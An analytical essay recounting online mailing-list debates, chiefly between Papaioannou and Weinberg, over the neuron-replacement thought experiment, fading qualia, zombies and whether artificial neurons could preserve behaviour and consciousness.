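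Meeker objected that replacement parts are supposed to leave behaviour unchanged in all circumstances, whereas acting is limited to a particular situation. Weinberg said his device worked in every situation, forever. Meeker replied that acting would then be no different from being. Weinberg disagreed, because you could always choose not to act. Meeker pointed out that there would then be a circumstance in which you would behave differently. Weinberg changed the device into an "auto-pilot", a second brain like a conjoined twin's that you could switch on and off at will, much as you can take over your own breathing. He added that someone might choose to leave it on forever.

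Meeker was right, because a person who could switch the auto-pilot off differs from one who could not, even if the occasion never arises. Also, Papaioannou's argument is about removing neurons, whereas the new version adds a second brain to an intact one and leaves open whether the second brain would be conscious.

The other half of Weinberg's opening message was about damage. He said that if he burned one region of your brain with a hot wire you would lose the ability to speak, and if he burned another you would forget all your physics and mathematics. He asked whether any combination of burns could make a dead person speak. He also argued that a computer resumes working when its burnt-out motherboard is replaced, but a living thing whose power supply has failed never runs again. Papaioannou replied only that medicine already replaces body parts that break down. He could have added that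 brain cells die soon after their blood supply stops, while a computer's parts survive being switched off, which is enough to explain the contrast. Burning a region also puts nothing in its place, so it is not evidence about functional equivalents.

Stephen P. King, who often sympathised with Weinberg, sided with Papaioannou "a bit" here. He thought the obstacle was technical, not one of principle, although a neuron has its own power supply and repair system and a substitute might need to copy all of it. Weinberg insisted that the principle was different. He wrote that nobody can have a prosthetic head, because without a head there is no "you" to have it. Papaioannou asked how anyone could test this, and compared it to a belief that photographing people destroys their souls. The photographed person behaves as before and sincerely claims to be the same, but a believer can say that an identical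 copy would do the same. Weinberg conceded that for a photograph there is nothing better to go on than the person's own view.

After they discussed how to test an implant, Weinberg said that he fully supported augmenting and repairing brains and objected only to replacing them. Papaioannou asked whether he thought people would feel normal with 20 per cent of the brain replaced but not with 21. Weinberg answered that someone may function with one brain tumour but not with several. Papaioannou then supposed that thousands of people had implants that passed every test, and asked why someone with twelve would be fine but start to act strangely with a thirteenth. Weinberg replied that nobody can detect dementia from the first plaque in the brain, and that a dose of LSD may have no effect when a slightly larger one causes hours of hallucinations.

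Effects like these have thresholds because plaques, tumours and drugs interfere with the cells around them, and enough interference eventually becomes noticeable. Implants that pass on the right signals do not interfere, so no interference builds up. When Papaioannou asked Weinberg how he could know what would happen, Weinberg said that he understood what makes consciousness different from a machine, and Papaioannou replied that he did not.

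Weinberg also argued that since implants have no experiences, a collection of connected implants has none either. Most people would not accept the same reasoning applied to atoms and brains. Weinberg could accept it because he thought that all matter senses. But on that view the silicon in an implant senses something too, so he was again relying on his claim that inorganic matter has the wrong sort of experience.

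Papaioannou kept returning to the patient who notices helplessly that his experiences are disappearing while he behaves as if everything were fine. Weinberg gave his best answer on 2 October. He said that people who have dementia or are falling-down drunk do not watch their own decline like detached observers, because there is not enough of them left to do so. This answers Papaioannou's description of the patient, but a patient who did not notice the loss would be a partial zombie. Weinberg avoided that result by denying that the patient would behave normally. He said that people will get used to it if you replace a building here and there in New York City, but that the city fails if you replace too much. The patient's brain would likewise have glitches that gave it away. Weinberg was again describing replacements that do not perform the function of the parts they replace.

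The two also disagreed about blindness. Weinberg had said that a drug could make the visual cortex of someone blind from birth work just like a sighted person's, and the person would still see no colours. Papaioannou replied that such a person's cortex has not developed properly, and that he would be able to see if his eyes were corrected and his brain rewired. He guessed that Weinberg would call him blind even then, for lack of some "spirit of visual essence". Weinberg was annoyed. In his last message to Papaioannou in the thread, he said that he proposed nothing supernatural and that the person would learn to see very quickly if doctors fixed both the eyes and the brain. This is almost what Papaioannou had said, though Weinberg was presumably thinking of living tissue.

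## Where the two parted and why the threads did not settle it

Papaioannou and Weinberg nearly agreed about how to cure blindness, but they still disagreed about whether a device very unlike a neuron could leave the neurons around it behaving as before, whether normal behaviour and sincere reports are good evidence of experience, and whether a neuron's function includes the material it is made of. The argument made so little progress largely because Weinberg often answered a question about one of these with a claim about another.

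### Replacing a neuron without disturbing its neighbours

Mazer made the most careful case for replacement in July 2011, arguing that a cell affects the rest of the brain only through what crosses its boundary. He based this on physical reductionism, the idea that a complex system's behavior results from its basic parts interacting under universal laws. He thought quantum entanglement, which might seem to be an exception because it links the properties of distant particles, probably did not matter for how neurons interact.

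Mazer's example of a replacement was a tiny computer made of carbon nanotubes. It would detect incoming neurotransmitters, calculate how the original neuron would have responded, and release the right chemicals from a store. Two adjacent computers could skip the chemicals and simulate the exchange. He also required the device to affect the growth and death of its neighbours' synapses, the connections between neurons, as the original neuron would have. He had therefore already allowed for a brain that changes as it learns.

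Weinberg replied that "there is no boundary like that", because neurons themselves make and receive the neurotransmitters. Mazer answered that the boundary did not have to be a natural one, such as the edge of a cell, and that the same principle would hold however you divided the brain. A neuron also cannot detect whether a cell or a machine made the molecule it receives.

Mazer's answer seems right. To resist it, Weinberg had to say that something affects the neighbours without crossing the boundary, or that no device could work out and produce the right outputs. He did not clearly say either. He told Mazer that he accepted reductionism "as far as the physical side of things is concerned". When Mazer asked whether he rejected functional equivalents because he rejected the principle about boundaries, he said no and explained that inorganic systems can have only inorganic qualia, although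 Mazer had asked about behaviour.

Papaioannou pressed Weinberg on the physics, writing in Mazer's thread that nobody had evidence of magical processes inside neurons. Weinberg replied that subjectivity was the magic process. In October 2011 Papaioannou asked what happens at the molecular level when the mind acts on a neuron. A neuron fires because ions (charged atoms) move through channels in its membrane, which open in response to a voltage or a neurotransmitter. If the mind starts this process, something must open the channels.

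Weinberg compared brain activity to a flat slice of a solid object. He said that nothing impossible happens in the slice, but that the solid influences the slice's pattern over time. He argued that when he decides he likes the Red Sox, the charge in thousands of neurons changes at once, much as clenching a fist moves the fingernails and the dirt under them. Papaioannou said this did not answer his question, and asked whether ion channels changed shape with no force on them or sodium ions came from nowhere.

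Papaioannou was right to insist, because if the ions always move as physics predicts, a device would not have to copy any separate effect of the mind. If they sometimes move otherwise, physicists could in principle detect the difference. Weinberg might have said that physics leaves some outcomes to chance and that the mind settles them, but he would then have had to explain why a device that produced the same outcomes with the same probabilities would not work. A year later Papaioannou asked which physical law a working set of implants would break. Weinberg said none, and that he was only exposing a false assumption that the implants were equivalent.

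Weinberg also granted more about machines than his position allowed. When Mazer said he was asking only about behaviour, Weinberg replied that of course you could produce something that acts as if it is conscious, and gave a YouTube video as an example. Mazer pointed out that a recording cannot answer new questions. Weinberg then imagined a few hundred videos linked by software, so that you could talk with the person on the screen. He asked whether Mazer would call the video conscious if the software were functionally equivalent to human intelligence in every way.

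This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks intelligent behaviour guarantees consciousness. But if software could match everything a person might say, it is hard to see why no device could match the output of a single cell. Nine days later, in the same thread, Weinberg told 1Z that no imitation could pass for a person forever and that its real nature "leaks through sooner or later". He told Marchal that a digital brain might not fool a cat or a baby. Perhaps he meant all along that a machine could fool people only for a while, but he assumed much more in his question to Mazer.

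The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also rejects the replacement premise, but his grounds do not require matter to have feelings. He doubts that very different materials could do a neuron's job, because neurons do much more than pass simple signals to one another. A functionalist can share this doubt. It does not contradict Mazer's principle, since anything with the same effects at the boundary would still leave the neighbouring cells undisturbed. But the more effects a device must produce, the more like a cell it has to be, and perhaps only a cell could produce them all. Papaioannou had accepted in 2009 that a computer model of a brain might have to include molecules. An implant in a living brain has a harder task than a model, because it must physically produce the effects that the model only calculates.

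### Behaviour and sincere report

Suppose replacement works and the patient behaves normally. Mazer said that we have access only to our own experience, so we infer other people's experiences from behaviour like ours. Weinberg replied that consciousness has no external behaviours, and that we merely recognise our own feelings in things that remind us of ourselves.

On this view the patient's behaviour proves little, but Weinberg could still believe that other people are conscious, because they have brains like his and behave like him. These two kinds of evidence normally agree, but an implant changes the brain without changing the behaviour, and nobody has experience of which to trust when they conflict. Papaioannou trusted behaviour, including what the patient sincerely says, while Weinberg trusted what the brain is made of.

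However, Weinberg was reluctant to accept what this implied. On 19 July 2011, in Mazer's thread, he listed ways in which vision might change if the visual cortex lost its DNA. Sight might seem to come from behind the ears, colours might look lighter or more saturated, as in a dream, or the person might feel that someone else's eyes were doing the seeing. Resch asked whether the person would ever report any of this, since the nerves that control the vocal cords were behaving as usual. Weinberg could have answered no, but he shifted the discussion from unreported experience to whether replacement was possible. He said that without DNA the network might be affected after all, and compared the change to replacing water with heavy water.

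The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and David Udell have since objected, while granting the replacement premise, that the argument relies on introspection, a person's own judgement of what he is experiencing. Anyone who doubts that silicon can support experience also has reason to doubt the introspection of a brain that is partly silicon. The patient would say that he sees perfectly well even if he were blind. This does not show that the patient is wrong, but it explains why his word would not persuade someone with Weinberg's doubts.

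Mogensen also grants the premise but tries to avoid the strange conclusion that a patient's experiences could fade without his noticing. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries, just as no single hair separates a bald man from one who is not. He also assumes that conscious brain activity is holistic, so that neurons contribute to experience only as parts of a larger whole. If both assumptions are true, replacing neurons need not turn bright red into pale pink. Instead, the patient may reach a stage at which it is indeterminate whether he is conscious at all, and later a stage at which he definitely is not.

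Vagueness also weakens Papaioannou's argument that, if qualia could not fade, replacing a single particle would have to make them vanish. If the boundary is vague, no single particle has to make the difference. Mogensen's alternative is odd too, because a patient on the borderline of consciousness would still discuss the basketball game as fluently as ever. Both assumptions are open to dispute. But his objection is more useful to an opponent of Papaioannou than Weinberg's prediction of dementia, because it does not require the implants to malfunction.

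Papaioannou and Weinberg had no test that could settle their disagreement. When Papaioannou asked why a thirteenth implant should make someone act strangely, Weinberg answered that this depended on who was defining "strange". In the same thread he suggested that a device that made no mistakes would not have human intelligence, and that its mistakes would have to come from "the same personal agendas of living beings". But a functional equivalent would make the same mistakes as the neurons it replaced, so an observer could not tell from the mistakes alone whether any agenda lay behind them.

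### What counts as function

Some of the disagreement was about the word "function", which Papaioannou used for a part's effects on its neighbours. Weinberg told Mazer that separating a neuron's internal structure from what it does was "a nonsense distinction". When Mazer described the nanotube computer, Weinberg said it would not be equivalent to a real neuron even if it released the right neurotransmitters, because a real neuron feels and intends, whereas the computer calculates and imitates.

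If feeling is part of a neuron's function, a device without feeling cannot be its functional equivalent. This is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how the device's neighbours would behave. Papaioannou could have accepted Weinberg's use of "function" and asked about a device that merely had the same effects as a neuron. Weinberg's answer to Mazer suggests that the brain would then behave normally but lack human experience, a result he tried to avoid elsewhere.

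In the same thread, 1Z came close to separating the issues. 1Z wrote that a substitute has to be identical only in the relevant respects, and that although every respect might turn out to be relevant, someone would have to argue for that with evidence. Weinberg said that nobody could know which respects were relevant, and asked what the relevant aspects of yellow were. 1Z said that it does not matter what is inside a functional black box. Weinberg replied, "It does if you ARE the black box."

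This is his best line in the thread, and in it he identifies what the two sides disagreed about. The contents of the box do not matter to anything outside it. The neuron-replacement argument is supposed to settle whether they matter to the person whose brain the box is part of, so calling the brain a black box does not settle it. But being the box does not tell you what it would be like with different contents, and Weinberg knew only what it was like to have a brain of living cells.

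### Yes or no

Mazer wanted to settle the question of behaviour first and put it to Weinberg in two messages on 13 July 2011. He had already asked Weinberg which premise of the thought experiment he rejected. Weinberg came closest to answering directly on 14 July, when he said that it depended on how different the artificial neurons were, and then, "For the purposes of this thread, let's say no." His reason was that a neuron artificial enough to deserve the name would have an inauthentic consciousness, so even his "no" was about experience rather than behaviour.

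Weinberg's motives are a matter of guesswork. He may have been avoiding the question, and Resch half-jokingly accused him of something similar when Weinberg said that zombies and fading qualia were "not applicable" in his model. Resch answered that they were either possible in it or not. A more generous explanation is that Weinberg thought discussing behaviour first would concede something important. He told Mazer that no external behaviour is free of qualia, and that this was his point.

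Weinberg could still have granted the premise for the sake of argument, as he expected others to do for him. When Meeker raised doubts about his perfect acting device in September 2012, Weinberg replied that one has to accept the premise of a thought experiment or explain why it is unworkable. He added that he had repeatedly explained what was wrong with the zombie assumption, but his explanations usually relied on his own theory of matter, which nobody he was arguing with had accepted.

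Papaioannou's yes-or-no question of 20 July 2011 did not help settle the debate, because it covered both behaviour and consciousness. Someone who thought that only behaviour would stay the same could not give a simple answer. Mazer had carefully kept the two separate. Weinberg answered Papaioannou that it depended entirely on how artificial the neurons were, since car parts made of chewing gum or ice might also work for a while.

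They also misunderstood each other's language. Papaioannou wrote that what mattered was how the replacements behaved "from the point of view of the biological neurons", plainly meaning their effects on those neurons. Weinberg replied that nobody could know what a neuron's point of view would be, so the contents of the cell might matter after all. Meeker pointed out that neurons do not have points of view, but Weinberg disputed that too.

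### A new picture of the cosmos

In Mazer's thread on 14 July 2011, Weinberg set out the five points of the reordering of the cosmos that he wanted to discuss. He claimed that mind and body were "perpendicular topologies" of one continuum, that free will was the interior of determinism, and that perception was the interior of general relativity. He also claimed that quantum mechanics was a misinterpretation of atoms sensing one another, and that time, space and gravity were void and the speed of light was not a speed. He said his aim was the broadest possible description that left nothing out, rather than "meticulous logical deduction".

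Marchal went through the list the next day, asking for definitions and answering two of the points with only a question mark. Topology is a branch of mathematics, and he did not know what it could mean for two topologies to be perpendicular. Weinberg said he was not sure whether he meant the phrase literally or figuratively. On 17 July Marchal told him that this "says it all", and that anyone discussing fundamental matters has to explain everything from the beginning and state their assumptions. Weinberg replied that he was not trying to make a good theory but to describe the cosmos as it is, and that the cosmos is both literal and figurative.

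Marchal's complaint was justified. Nobody can test or even deny a claim without knowing what it means, and Weinberg's vocabulary let him restate his position whenever someone objected. 1Z made a similar complaint in April 2012, the morning after Weinberg told Papaioannou why we did not evolve as zombies. Apparently referring to that answer, 1Z posted, "I have no idea what any of that means."

Weinberg had a similar complaint about Marchal. On 22 July he told Marchal that being referred to Marchal's work on comp was like being told that the Bible explains it. Marchal replied the next morning that anyone could follow the first six steps of his argument without a textbook. Later that day Weinberg said he could more or less follow those six but was stuck on the seventh. He thought the argument dealt with what a person might write in a diary, not with what it is like to be that person.

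Marchal had meanwhile asked Weinberg several times what in living matter a computer could not imitate. Weinberg answered that it was the experience of a human life. For Weinberg this was the whole point, but it was of little use to Marchal, who was looking for something in the body that would make its behaviour uncomputable.

### How the exchanges ended

Mazer's last known message in his own thread is dated 13 July, the day before Weinberg posted his five points. Mazer had asked about the behaviour of neurons and was given a theory of light and gravity in reply. He may have given up or been busy.

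In his last known message there, on 21 July, Papaioannou again asked Weinberg to address the possibility that someone might go blind without noticing. Weinberg said he already had, and Meeker and 1Z took over the questioning. By 23 July they had moved on to Weinberg's claim that muscles contract out of sympathy with the nerves. 1Z asked whether paralysing toxins made muscles "cool and disinterested" or made nerves "aloof and uncommunicative".

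The torture thread of 2012 also ended without an answer. On 2 October Weinberg sent Papaioannou a long reply about dementia, blindness and New York City, and asked whether he thought a Hungarian baby with the eyes and visual cortex of a 40-year-old Chinese man could read Chinese. Papaioannou did not reply in the thread, but the two were arguing about neurons again less than two weeks later.

The others continued the discussion without them. Marchal and King discussed whether a whole is greater than its parts, and Marchal observed that you cannot make coffee with just one part of a coffee machine. John Mikes asked how much of a person a teleporter would have to transmit, and pointed out that even believers in reincarnation do not expect a person to remember having been an ant. In the last message, on 3 October, King speculated that all motion is teleportation over very small distances.
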